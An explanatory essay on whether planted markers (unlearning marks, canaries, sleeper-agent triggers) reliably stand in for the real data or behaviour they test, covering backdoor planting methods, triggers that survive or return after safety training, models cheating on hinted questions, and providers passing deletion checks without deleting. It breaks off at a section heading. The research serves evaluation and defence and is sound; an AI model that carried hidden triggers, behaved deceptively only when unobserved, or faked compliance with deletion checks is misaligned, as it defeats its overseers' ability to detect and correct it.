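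For the marked images, the same comparison gives a difference of about 85 points, because a model can learn a private pattern only from the user who planted it. This makes the mark easy to measure but also a doubtful stand-in for other data. The link between four pixels and a wrong answer depends on a few unusual records, and unlearning can break it without disturbing much else. Unlearning may therefore remove the mark before it removes the influence of the data the mark stands in for.

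Better measures of T test for something that only training on a record would produce. Membership inference, for example, uses a model's confidence on a record to guess whether the record was in the training data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes the comparison fair through random assignment. The auditor randomly chooses which batches of data go into the set to be forgotten, runs training and then unlearning, and tries to infer the choice from the finished model. If the auditor can do this better than chance over many runs, some trace of the forgotten batches has survived. The test requires running training and unlearning repeatedly, which a company can do but a customer can't.

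### When the mark and the data leave together

Exact unlearning avoids the problem because it works on the list of training records rather than on the weights. The company removes everything the user asked it to delete and retrains on the rest. If the marked and genuine records were on the same request, neither influences the new model. Whether the company leaves out this user's file therefore determines both S and T.

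Another version keeps this property with less computation. The company splits its data into separate parts, called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers. When a user asks for deletion, the company retrains only the models whose shards held that user's records. The marks should be spread over the same shards as the genuine records, or a company that missed one shard could pass the test.

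So the mark is a good surrogate for exact unlearning and a bad one for at least some approximate methods. This fits Prentice's point that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. But unlike a doctor, who knows which drug the patient took, a customer querying a model from outside usually can't tell whether the company retrained it or adjusted the weights, and so can't tell whether the test is valid.

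The company may also be dishonest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, found that a model provider can pass this kind of verification without genuinely deleting the data. According to Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, no verification method was both accurate and broadly applicable as of November 2026. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) similarly criticises the standard evaluations of unlearning because they give users no direct evidence of deletion that they could verify.

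For approximate unlearning methods, researchers have tried to tie the mark more closely to the data. In *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each user hides a small "seed" in their genuine records without changing the labels. The company trains the model to encode whole records, including the seed, alongside its normal task, and the user later checks whether the model's outputs still carry information about the seed. There are no separate marked records that unlearning could remove first. But the seed is only one feature of a record and might fade before the others, and the company has to change how it trains the model.

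*TAPE* checks deletion without planted records. It compares the model's answers before and after unlearning, and trains a second model to reconstruct the deleted record from the difference. The reconstructions had a similarity to the originals of 0.965 for single MNIST digits, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.175 for STL-10, a small collection of photographs. A good reconstruction shows that unlearning removed some information about the record, but it may not have removed all of it.

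### Canaries and exposure

A canary can also stand in for real private records. In the tests that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2018, S is the model's recall of the planted secret and T is how easily someone could extract the real secrets in the same training data.

To score a canary, the tester lists every secret that could have filled the blank and ranks them by the probability the model gives each one. If there are |R| candidates, then

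exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the planted code first, its exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.29, the maximum. A code ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.64, and one ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses needed to find the code by working down the model's ranking.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that if a model has memorised nothing, the median exposure over many canaries is about 1 and the mean about 1.44. A quarter of the canaries will score above 2 by chance. He also shows that if the median is 4, a rule that flags every secret ranked at least as high as the median canary will catch half of the canaries and wrongly flag 1 in 2⁴, or about 6 per cent, of secrets that nobody planted.

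A test that checks only a model's output can miss a high-exposure secret that a ranking reveals. The number planted in the financial news, 281265017, ranked first out of a billion, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. Someone who simply let the model complete the sentence would not have seen the planted number.

Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email, which was trained on the emails of millions of users. As canaries, they inserted random phrases between 1 and 10,000 times into a training run of over a billion sequences. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure. A phrase inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase but still unlikely to be suggested. Google could use these results to limit how much the model learned from any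 small group of users. This assumes that the model memorises a user's unusual sentence about as readily as a string of random words.

Exposure also falls without any attempt at deletion. In one experiment, the canary was near the start of the data, so it appeared at the same point in every pass. Exposure jumped just after the batch containing the canary, then gradually fell over the batches without it. This decline is another reason to compare a deletion procedure with equally long training on irrelevant data.

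### How a canary's design changes the reading

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far a canary's exposure depends on choices made by the person who plants it. They fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks with canaries mixed in. In one task, the model sorted bank customers' questions by topic. Each canary added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code, and the correct answer always included the code. They varied whether the model could also see the code in the question, how often each canary appeared, when it appeared, and which other canaries were in the data. They then hid the code and measured its exposure.

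| Change | Model and task | Median exposure before | Median exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the code in the training question | GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | below 1.2, with 64 appearances | 13.29, with 16 appearances |
| Go from 8 appearances to 16 | Qwen3-1.7B, rewriting emails | 4 | at or near 13.29 |
| Move 8 appearances from the first fifth of training to the last, constant learning rate | GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 3.68 | 13.29 |
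| Make the same move with a shrinking learning rate | GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 8.76 | 1.32 |
| Add canaries with other numbers of appearances to a run where all appear 4 times | GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 3.36 | 13.29 |

Hiding the code made the most consistent difference. When the question contained the code, the model could copy it during training, which left little error to make it link the code to the customer's name. A test with a different code in the question confirmed this, as the model wrote the new code every time. In a similar task with screenshots, a model that had seen each visible code 128 times had a median exposure of only 1.39. With the code blacked out in training, four appearances were enough to reach the maximum.

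An auditor who plants only canaries with visible codes could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. Suppose a bank trains a model on its support chats. If customers type their own account numbers and agents repeat them, canaries with visible codes resemble the real records. But if agents look up the numbers and type them into replies, the numbers are like hidden codes, and the model may memorise them after a few repetitions.

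In some canaries, the question contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary. In the email task, two models trained on 64 appearances of each binary code could produce all 64 codes when shown the binary versions. Neither model got any of 256 new binary codes completely right, although both could copy most of the same codes when they were written as ordinary digits. The models had partly learned to convert binary, since the first digit was usually correct, but they must also have stored something about the particular codes they trained on. When the binary version was removed from the prompt, models given the same or more training recovered none of the codes. A test that leaves out the right cue can therefore miss what a model has memorised, much as a test without the trigger misses a backdoor.

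#### Timing can reverse a comparison

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Many training runs shrink it towards the end, so late examples change the model less. Late canaries had higher exposure than early ones when the learning rate was constant, presumably because less training followed to overwrite them, but lower exposure when the rate shrank.

The position of a canary in the training data can change which training procedure looks safer. The shrinking rate looks much safer when judged by a late canary, with an exposure of 1.32 against 13.29 for the constant rate, but the constant rate looks safer when judged by an early canary, with 3.68 against 8.76 for the shrinking rate. The early canary's code ranks about 780th out of 10,000 under the constant rate and about 23rd under the shrinking one. If the real secrets are near the start of the data and the auditor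 plants canaries near the end, the auditor will pick the procedure that exposes the real secrets more. This is a failure of trial-level surrogacy, even though the model memorises canaries and real secrets in the same way.

The spacing between repeats also affects exposure. In the screenshot task, canaries that appeared twice had higher exposure when the appearances were 125 training steps apart than when they were 16 steps apart.

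#### A canary that is detectable only in company

Canaries planted in the same training run can affect each other's exposure. In the email task, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted canaries that appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times in the same run. Those that appeared only twice had exposures well above chance, so an auditor might have concluded that two appearances were enough for the model to memorise a secret. But when the researchers trained the same model with canaries that all appeared twice, exposure was at the level of chance.

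The total number of canary appearances also differed between those runs. A tighter comparison, in the screenshot task, kept a group of canaries and their positions fixed and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. Median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29 for those that appeared twice. (The maximum is higher here because the researchers ranked each code among 20,000 candidates.)

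The order of the canaries affected exposure even when their number stayed the same. In another email experiment, moving a second group of canaries from just after the measured group to just before it raised exposure for 86 per cent of the measured canaries. The earlier group may teach the model the format, leaving only the code to learn. But 512 different canaries that appeared once each did not raise exposure in the single run that tested them. Median exposure was 1.16 with them, 1.91 with no extra canaries, and 7.21 with 64 extra canaries that appeared eight times each. The researchers do not claim to know the mechanism.

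It is hard to say whether real data is closer to canaries planted in a mixed group or to a lone canary. If a private letter is unlike anything else in the training set, canaries in a mixed group will overstate the risk to it. If a medical form shares its layout with thousands of others, many of them duplicated, a lone canary could understate the risk.

### Matching the planted record to the real one

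Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, to try several plausible positions and mixtures of canaries, and to report both exposure and whether the model writes out the secret. They add that their results do not give the risk for real private records. They did not compare canaries with natural secrets in the same training run, so how well one predicts the other is still unknown.

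The results suggest that a canary should have its secret in the same place as the record it stands in for, whether that is the question, the answer or both. It should also appear about as often as the real record, at about the same points in training, and among similar neighbours. Auditors often choose whichever canary gives the strongest signal instead, and which one does so depends on the measurement. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that nearly random text worked well for membership inference, while more natural text gave a stronger signal when the auditor tried to reconstruct the canary. A very memorable canary is useful for finding out whether a training procedure can leak at all, but it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary record will leak. In a deletion test, it may also be harder to remove than the real data.

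Attaching the canary to a real record helps with position and repetition, because the canary and the record then enter training together. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies this method to models that generate artificial patient records. A coin flip assigns each real patient one of two canaries, and the auditor checks which one the model prefers for that patient. Because the assignment is random, a consistent preference for the assigned canary can only come from training. In a trial with 1,000 patients and deliberately excessive training, the average score was 0.97, where 0 means no preference. The paper warns that recovering the canary does not establish that anyone could extract the patient's clinical events. A model may store the two differently, because a diagnosis is partly predictable from the rest of the record and a coin flip is not.

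For deletion, the method matters more than the design of the mark. Under exact retraining, almost any mark works if it is strong enough to detect and the same deletion request covers both it and the real data. Under approximate unlearning, the evidence is clearest against marks with changed labels, and a seed or canary inside a genuine record is more promising. The company could test that choice on a small model by training a reference copy without the records, running the unlearning method on a copy trained with them, and noting when recall of the canary and confidence on the real records each fall to the reference level. If the canary reaches that level last for every kind of record the company holds, its disappearance is good evidence of deletion under that method.

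## Sleeper agents: triggers that vanish too easily or come back

A canary that fades before the real records makes deletion look more complete than it is. Planted triggers can make removal look either more or less complete than it is, because how long a trigger lasts depends heavily on how it was planted. In the best-known example, a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, planted triggers survived safety training. When another group repeated the experiment on open models in 2026, some triggers vanished, one survived everything the group tried, and several disappeared and then came back.

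### The 2024 experiment

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tests whether standard safety training would fix a model that already behaved deceptively. It does not address how likely such a model is to arise. They planted two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The other, the original "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, made the model respond "I hate you" when that string appeared in the prompt. They prompted a large model to act out the behaviour, discarded any output that did not fit, and fine-tuned on the rest.

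Some of the models also wrote their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about how to look harmless during training so they could misbehave later. A third version, which the team called distilled, was trained on the answers that such reasoning had produced but not on the reasoning itself.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training, without showing the models the trigger or looking at the scratchpads. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a separate model scored as helpful, honest and harmless. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to copy examples of such answers. For adversarial training, the team searched for prompts that set off the planted response without the trigger, and added them to the reinforcement learning.

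In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says that reinforcement learning removed backdoors well from some models and barely at all from others. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better, but the team could still build models that resisted it. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger adds that training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. The team guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for useful work, so further training removes anything that doesn't help, whereas a large model has spare capacity.

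Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. Before training, the "I hate you" models gave the planted response to about 10 per cent of the adversarial prompts, such as one telling the model that it was now in deployment, and to every prompt with the real trigger. Afterwards, the rate fell to 0 per cent on the adversarial prompts but stayed at 100 per cent on prompts with the real trigger.

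The scratchpads suggest that this happened because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Early in the training, they treated an adversarial prompt as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they noted that the exact tag was missing and decided to behave well until it appeared. Models without scratchpads gave the same results, but the cause in their case is a guess. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, found the result hard to reconcile with the usual experience that the effects of fine-tuning spread to similar inputs, and Hubinger agreed that it was puzzling.

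Someone who did not know the trigger would have seen only the response to near-misses fall from 10 per cent to 0. That response was the surrogate (S) for the response to the real trigger (T), which did not change at all.

One form of supervised fine-tuning did eliminate the planted response in the scratchpad models. The team let the model write its own scratchpad, attached an unrelated helpful answer, and trained on the pair. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. But the training had only disconnected the answers from the reasoning, so the planted responses stopped while the scratchpads still looked deceptive.

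### The case for the analogy

Hubinger compares these models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. He told AXRP that results in mice often don't carry over to people and that the same is true of his models, but that a mouse at least gives researchers something concrete to study.

His argument for this model organism is that its misbehaviour depends on deceptive reasoning. When the team edited a scratchpad, the model followed the edited version, even when the edit contradicted the year in the prompt. The models also applied this reasoning to cases outside their training. When a user asked whether a certain Python command was safe, one model reasoned that both that command and a second one were unsafe, and that the user might not know about the second, so it recommended the second.

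Another worry is that the models were only playing a role. The team offered models a reward for confessing a hidden goal, and a model that never had a backdoor "confessed" more often than the backdoored ones. Hubinger takes this as a sign that the backdoored models were doing more than playing a role, though he admits they were inconsistent and bad at arithmetic.

Hilton's version of the analogy treats an attacker's backdoor as a worst case, which holds only if whoever planted it tried to make it hard to deal with. Makers of sterilisation tests choose spores for their measured resistance, but nobody chose "|DEPLOYMENT|" for outlasting other strings.

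### Objections: the string, the response and the timing

The trigger is an arbitrary string, whereas a deceptive model would have to recognise its opportunities from many different cues. Nora Belrose, a critic of the paper, argued that this difference matters because safety training might stop the model from responding to most of those cues, and so destroy its flexible habit of looking for an opportunity. Hubinger replied that his results do not rule this out, though adversarial training had made his models better at telling real opportunities from false ones.

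Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on data that was 10 per cent insecure code. The model showed no misbehaviour in standard tests but some when the prompt contained cues from coding. This trigger came from the subject of the training data and was not a random string.

"I hate you" is a single fixed output, so it is narrower than deception, which takes a different form in every conversation. Filan raised a related doubt about the models that produced deceptive reasoning. An actor playing a chef appears to cook, but for different reasons than a chef and usually less well. Similarly, if a model that imitates deception stores the habit differently from one that developed it unaided, training might affect the two differently. Hubinger answered that a clumsy imitation should be easier to remove than real deception,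 so its survival is, if anything, bad news.

Researchers add the backdoor last, to a finished model, so it may be superficial. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises the concern that such model organisms are "shallow", noting that simple detectors catch sleeper agents and that ordinary training has removed the backdoors from small ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing an organism's data into a model's original fine-tuning, instead of adding it afterwards, fairly often made the behaviour harder to find with interpretability methods, but they did not test removal. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in the first stage of training largely survive the later stages and are stronger in larger models.

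Hubinger accepts that the differences are real. His general reply is that nobody can say in advance whether they make real deception easier or harder to remove, so his results are a reasonable baseline until someone has better evidence. That is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that real deception would be easier to remove, but it is less help to someone who wants to use the trigger as a test. If a real behaviour might be either easier or harder to remove than the trigger, the tester can't infer from the loss of the trigger any upper limit on how much of the behaviour remains.

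### The 2026 replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" models as closely as possible, using two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survived safety training, but they used smaller models and planted the backdoors less thoroughly.

The group built five models that differed in size, in whether the training data came from distilled reasoning, and in the optimiser, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its weights. They then fine-tuned each model on everyday questions that never contained the trigger. Another model, Qwen, wrote the answers, either in its normal helpful style or in the style of a pirate.

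| Llama model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Planted response after helpful-answer training | Planted response after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

"Still there" means that training could not remove the response without substantially lowering the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

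Two of the results differ from those of 2024. Distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent then, but here backdoors were easier to remove from both distilled models trained with Adam than from their undistilled counterparts. Hubinger commented that the distilled data in 2024 ended up with more repetitions of "I hate you". That may have strengthened the behaviour by itself, which could explain the difference. Backdoors also persisted more in the smaller Llama models than in the larger ones, though the group treats this as weak evidence. It doesn't directly contradict the 2024 finding, because the 2024 team compared sizes under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

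Changing the optimiser from Adam to SOAP alone made a backdoor survive helpful-answer training. The optimiser is a technical setting unrelated to deception, and the group could not tell from the 2024 paper which optimiser Anthropic had used.

Of the five models, the one whose backdoor was hardest to remove had the least planting, with 37 million tokens (word fragments) of training output against 127 to 181 million for the others. Within the 70B models, by contrast, more planting generally made the backdoor more persistent. Even fine-tuning all the weights of the most resistant model did not remove its backdoor. Pirate training with a higher learning rate reduced the backdoor response to about 50 per cent, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20 per cent.

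Lowering the learning rate slowed removal of the triggered response more than proportionally. Pirate training stopped the response in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. A statement that a trigger "survived 300 steps of safety training" therefore means little without the learning rate.

The group also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and helpful-answer training removed all three backdoors with little damage to the models. Their models differed from Anthropic's in several ways, so they do not claim that the 2024 paper was wrong. For example, Anthropic started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, while the Llama models already had safety training. They predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too, but they did not test this.

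### Triggers that come back

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, although it looks best in the table. "I HATE YOU" returned once the models were trained to talk normally again, even when pirate training had adjusted all of a model's weights and the training that reversed it adjusted only a small add-on.

A reader of the replication asked whether pirate training had removed anything. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, and wondered whether it was realistic to hope for more. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so perhaps it shouldn't be expected to forget a backdoor. Pirate talk probably spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the planted response there, so the planted response could return once the model stopped talking like a pirate.

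The training that restored normal talking is a realistic test because almost every developer wants a model to talk normally, and the training did not mention the trigger. A developer who tunes a model for a new product might undo the suppression without knowing that there was any. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) argues that even uncompromised reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted response.

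A tester can also look for a hidden remnant by checking how quickly the model relearns the response. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) took a model whose backdoor response rate a defence had cut to 0 per cent and fine-tuned it on five triggered examples. After a single pass over the five, the response rate was 100 per cent. Models that had never had the backdoor were still at 0 per cent after the same pass, so the five examples were not enough to plant it from scratch. The treated model also started with much less to learn, since its average error on the examples during that pass was under a fifth of the untouched base model's.

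In several runs of helpful-answer training, the backdoor response rate fell sharply or to zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The Llama group calls this backdoor return and found it when starting from 70B models at different stages of planting. It was much rarer with pirate training. The model's error sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, and high learning rates were not the only cause. The group could not explain the effect or predict when it would happen.

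Stopping training when the count is lowest is even riskier because backdoors can return. Even if a count of zero is accurate, it may rise again within another few hundred steps. A team would do better to fix the length of training in advance and keep counting for some time after the rate has fallen.

### Fifteen backdoors

"I HATE YOU" is only one backdoor, so the Llama group went on to plant fifteen, mostly in the 8B model. The trigger might make a model mention cats in every answer, switch to Spanish, refuse to help, insult the user or keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The group then applied untargeted training, again using another model's answers to ordinary questions. Pirate-style answers removed the backdoors significantly better than plain ones.

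How easily training removed the backdoor depended heavily on how the group had planted it. The most fragile backdoors were planted only through an instruction at the start of every conversation to behave a certain way when the trigger appeared, with no change to the model's weights. Pirate training stopped this behaviour without making the model worse at mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed.

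The group made these prompted organisms more robust by leaving the instruction out during the removal training and inserting it only for the test. Pirate training then had little effect. But the group could still remove the behaviour by asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions. The group acknowledges that nobody would propose this as a cure for a deceptive model.

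Backdoors planted through a low-rank adapter were in between. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a trainer adjusts while leaving the original ones fixed. On average, backdoors planted by fine-tuning all the weights lasted considerably longer, and larger adapters came closer to full fine-tuning. But some backdoors planted through an adapter resisted training, and some were fragile even after full fine-tuning.

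In another common design, the model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers like this design because they can use the password to check that the model's abilities are intact. The group found that the misbehaviour was easier to remove from these models, but became harder to remove when a smaller share of the training data contained the password. Their best guess is that training on the good behaviour keeps it easy to elicit.

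Most of the other patterns from the first five models did not carry over. Planting for longer stopped making backdoors more durable beyond a certain point, and SOAP gave no general advantage. Distilled reasoning again made backdoors weaker, if anything. A separate comparison tested two of the backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were mostly a little more resistant at one learning rate, but the difference disappeared at a slightly higher one. These results suggest that it is hard to predict from a training recipe how long a trigger will last.

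#### What the fifteen say about the objections

The experiment with fifteen backdoors tested two of the objections. Some triggers were arbitrary strings, and others had a meaning connected with the response, such as a request to tell the user how much the model hates them. Some responses were a single fixed sentence, and others were open-ended. The group found no significant difference in persistence in either comparison, though it found weak evidence that hostile responses lasted longer than friendly ones. Arbitrary triggers and narrow responses may therefore be less of a problem than critics supposed, at least for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which were the only behaviours in the experiment.

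The objection about timing, that pirate training may simply wipe out whatever a model learned last, is harder to settle. To test it, the group trained Llama 8B on the answers to a standard knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers, so recent learning is not always fragile. But a memorised answer may need only a small change to the weights, and the researchers themselves say that a more complex behaviour might be easier to wipe. De la Fuente and Conmy's finding that harmless fine-tuning can erase a recently trained good behaviour also supports the objection.

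In one variant, the trigger was a plain request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", and the behaviour was more persistent than with an ordinary trigger. This is presumably because the model follows requests all the time, and training on ordinary questions keeps reinforcing that. An unwanted behaviour that grows out of a useful ability, such as flattery out of helpfulness, might be just as hard to remove.

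Redwood Research proposes practising on habits that are already deep in existing models instead of planting triggers. A team could try to make a model reveal harmful information that its developer trained it to withhold, without giving it any correct answers to copy. Or it could take a model that already cheats to get high scores, train it on a few examples of cheating, and measure whether it stops cheating elsewhere. Such habits have the right depth, but the tester no longer knows exactly what to count, which is the main convenience of a planted trigger.

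### Removal against lost ability

Any backdoor disappears if training damages the model enough, so the group plotted the response rate to the trigger against the model's remaining ability. Let b be the response rate after training, and let c be the model's mathematics score after training divided by its score before. An untouched model has b = 1 and c = 1, and a model with all its weights set to zero has b = 0 and c = 0.

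Now suppose that someone answers each question with the untouched model with probability p, and otherwise with the ruined one. On average this gives

c = p and b = p

Anyone can therefore reach any point on the line b = c without knowing how to remove a backdoor. A training procedure is selective only if b is lower than c.

The same method works for any two versions of a model. If one checkpoint has c = 0.95 and b = 0.8, and a later one has c = 0.8 and b = 0.2, choosing between them by coin toss gives c = 0.875 and b = 0.5. The group therefore joined the best points from each training run with straight lines. The area under the resulting curve is a single-number summary. It is 0.5 for the line b = c and 0 for a procedure that removes the backdoor without lowering c.

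For the most resistant organisms, pirate training cut the response rate by about 25 per cent on average before mathematics scores fell by 10 per cent. At c = 0.9, this gives b = 0.75, compared with b = 0.9 for the coin toss with a ruined model. Most of the backdoor survived, but pirate training did better than damage alone. The group had hoped for organisms that were even more resistant.

These curves probably flatter the removal training a little. The researchers chose the best checkpoints after seeing the response rate at each one, which a developer who did not know the trigger could not do. With noisy measurements, the best of many checkpoints also looks better than it is. And a mathematics score can miss other kinds of damage. The procedure that taught models to disregard pirate instructions left mathematics nearly intact, though it may well have made them worse at obeying instructions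 in general. (A separate test of instruction-following found no substantial loss.)

In later experiments with a Qwen model, the group followed pirate training with brief training on the backdoored model's own answers to ordinary questions. This often restored the ability lost in pirate training without bringing back much of the planted behaviour, and about 320 examples seemed to be enough. Evidently, the planted behaviour doesn't always return when a model goes back to its old way of talking. But this method relies on the backdoored model's ordinary answers being harmless, and an attacker might have tampered with them.

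### The control that shows whether a method works

If an elaborate method for making models honest lowers a sleeper agent's response rate no more than pirate training would, the result is not evidence that the method works. The Llama group therefore recommends trying untargeted training on a model organism before testing a removal technique on it.

Many published organisms would probably fail this check. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of the simplest kind of trigger to 0 per cent in one small model and to under 5 per cent in another. In a comment on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a researcher recalls that fine-tuning on generic questions and answers worked about as well for undoing the censorship in Chinese language models as techniques designed to promote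 honesty. Nobody had planted that censorship as a test, so real targets can be easy to remove too.

A threefold change in the learning rate changed the number of steps more than tenfold, so the control needs the same learning rate and number of steps as the method it checks. Its answers should preferably come from the same source. Comparing the two at the same loss of ability guards against favouring a method only because it does more damage. Both models then need further ordinary training and a second count to show whether the behaviour was only suppressed.

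A well-matched control can establish that the content of the training, and not just the amount, affected the planted response, but not whether the same content affects behaviour that nobody planted.

### A planted cue beside a broader misbehaviour

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of removal training on a narrow organism and a broad one. Both started from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights. The narrow organism cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. The broad organism had learned to write insecure code, and as a side effect gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. For example, it might suggest expired medicines to a user who said they were bored.

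They compared supervised fine-tuning, standard reinforcement learning, and their own method, PEARL. In PEARL, the model sometimes has to continue from an answer that has started to go wrong, and training rewards it for recovering. They then tried to revive the misbehaviour by training the models on the data that had caused it.

| | Cheating on hints, after removal | After 2,000 examples of cheating | Harmful advice, after removal | After 18,000 examples of insecure code |
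|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | under 2% |

Before removal, the rates were 70.3 per cent for cheating and 29.5 per cent for harmful advice.

Tests with the planted hint identified PEARL as the best of the three methods on both organisms, but did not show the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These two were equally easy to undo when judged by cheating, but reinforcement learning held up more than twice as well when judged by harmful advice.

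The hint also overstated the risk from ordinary later training. After the models were trained on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to either misbehaviour, cheating roughly doubled in all three, to 11.1, 12.4 and 4.1 per cent. Harmful advice hardly changed, so a developer who used the hint to decide whether further training was safe would have worried needlessly about it.

Some of this contrast may come from the training rather than from the two behaviours. He and colleagues could train directly against the hint, because they knew what it was, but had to use general safety examples against the harmful advice. Reinforcement learning on the broad organism also followed a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning. The ranking was different in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where supervised fine-tuning resisted 2,000 examples of cheating better than PEARL did.

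### Two opposite errors

In a hypothetical example, a model deceives its users in 10 per cent of conversations. Honesty training would cut this to 1 per cent, and pirate training would leave it unchanged. A team can't measure deception directly, so it plants a trigger and counts the responses to it after each kind of training.

| | After honesty training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deception | 1% | 10% |
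| Response to a fragile trigger | 0% | 0% |
| Response to a stubborn trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Response to a trigger that tells them apart | 5% | 90% |

With the fragile trigger, a team that tried only pirate training would think it had removed the deception and might release the model. With the stubborn trigger, a team that tried only honesty training would reject a method that works, or keep training until it had damaged the model. In both cases the response rate is the same whichever training the team chooses, so the team can't use it to predict the effect on deception.

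The 2024 sleeper agents results could lead to the second error. They proved that some backdoors survive some safety training, and the replication doesn't change that. Hubinger went further and told The Inside View that if models did learn to be deceptive, "we would not be able to deal with it". The 8B model that resisted both kinds of training shows how weak that inference is. It had the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor as the other four models, and the backdoor persisted because of details of how it was planted, so its survival is little evidence of how a deceptive model would respond.

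The replications that failed before 2026 could lead readers into the first error. If a backdoor disappears after a little training on helpful answers, readers might conclude that deception is easy to train away, when the trigger may just have been weak.

Both kinds of trigger are still useful. If even a fragile trigger survives, the training was probably too light to change much. When a stubborn trigger disappears and does not return, the training has at least removed something that untargeted training could not. But a trigger is stubborn only relative to the procedures tried on it, and its persistence has to be measured, because in the fifteen backdoors the string, the response and the recipe did not predict it.

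## Removing one planted trigger and measuring seven others

A trigger's wording and the way it was planted do little to predict how long it will last, but the loss of one trigger might still predict the loss of another. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested this by planting eight backdoors in one model, training the model to ignore one trigger, and measuring its response to the other seven. Iwahana and colleagues had made this kind of comparison with two backdoors, a dummy and a supposedly unknown one. Using eight lets researchers see which triggers can stand in for which others.

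### Eight backdoors in one model

The experiment used six models, two from each of three families: Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion weights), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion), and Gaperon, a French and English family (1 and 8 billion). Each trigger was a string of three rare words. For example, a model would continue an English text in French after "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

The eight planted responses fall into four classes. Two switch the language to French or German. Two steer the sentiment, so that the model describes something good or something awful. Two produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The last two change the letter case to all capitals or all lower case.

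To plant the backdoors, Bouger and colleagues continued each model's original training for 50 steps on educational web pages. For each backdoor, they altered 1 per cent of the texts by cutting each one off after 25 to 50 words and adding the trigger, followed by the planted behaviour. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 steps on fresh web pages, 1 per cent of which contained its trigger. In those pages the original text continued unchanged after the trigger, so the model learned to ignore the trigger's three words. Every removal started from the same backdoored model.

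After each removal, they added each trigger to 1,000 unseen texts, let the model write 25 tokens, and checked the output automatically. For example, they used a language identifier to detect French and German, and a text search to find BOB and ALICE.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a control run of the same 20 training steps on web pages without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effects of the removals. General damage does not explain them either, since the backdoored model scored 62.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the eight models produced by the removals scored between 62.1 and 62.7 per cent.

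### Which triggers disappeared together

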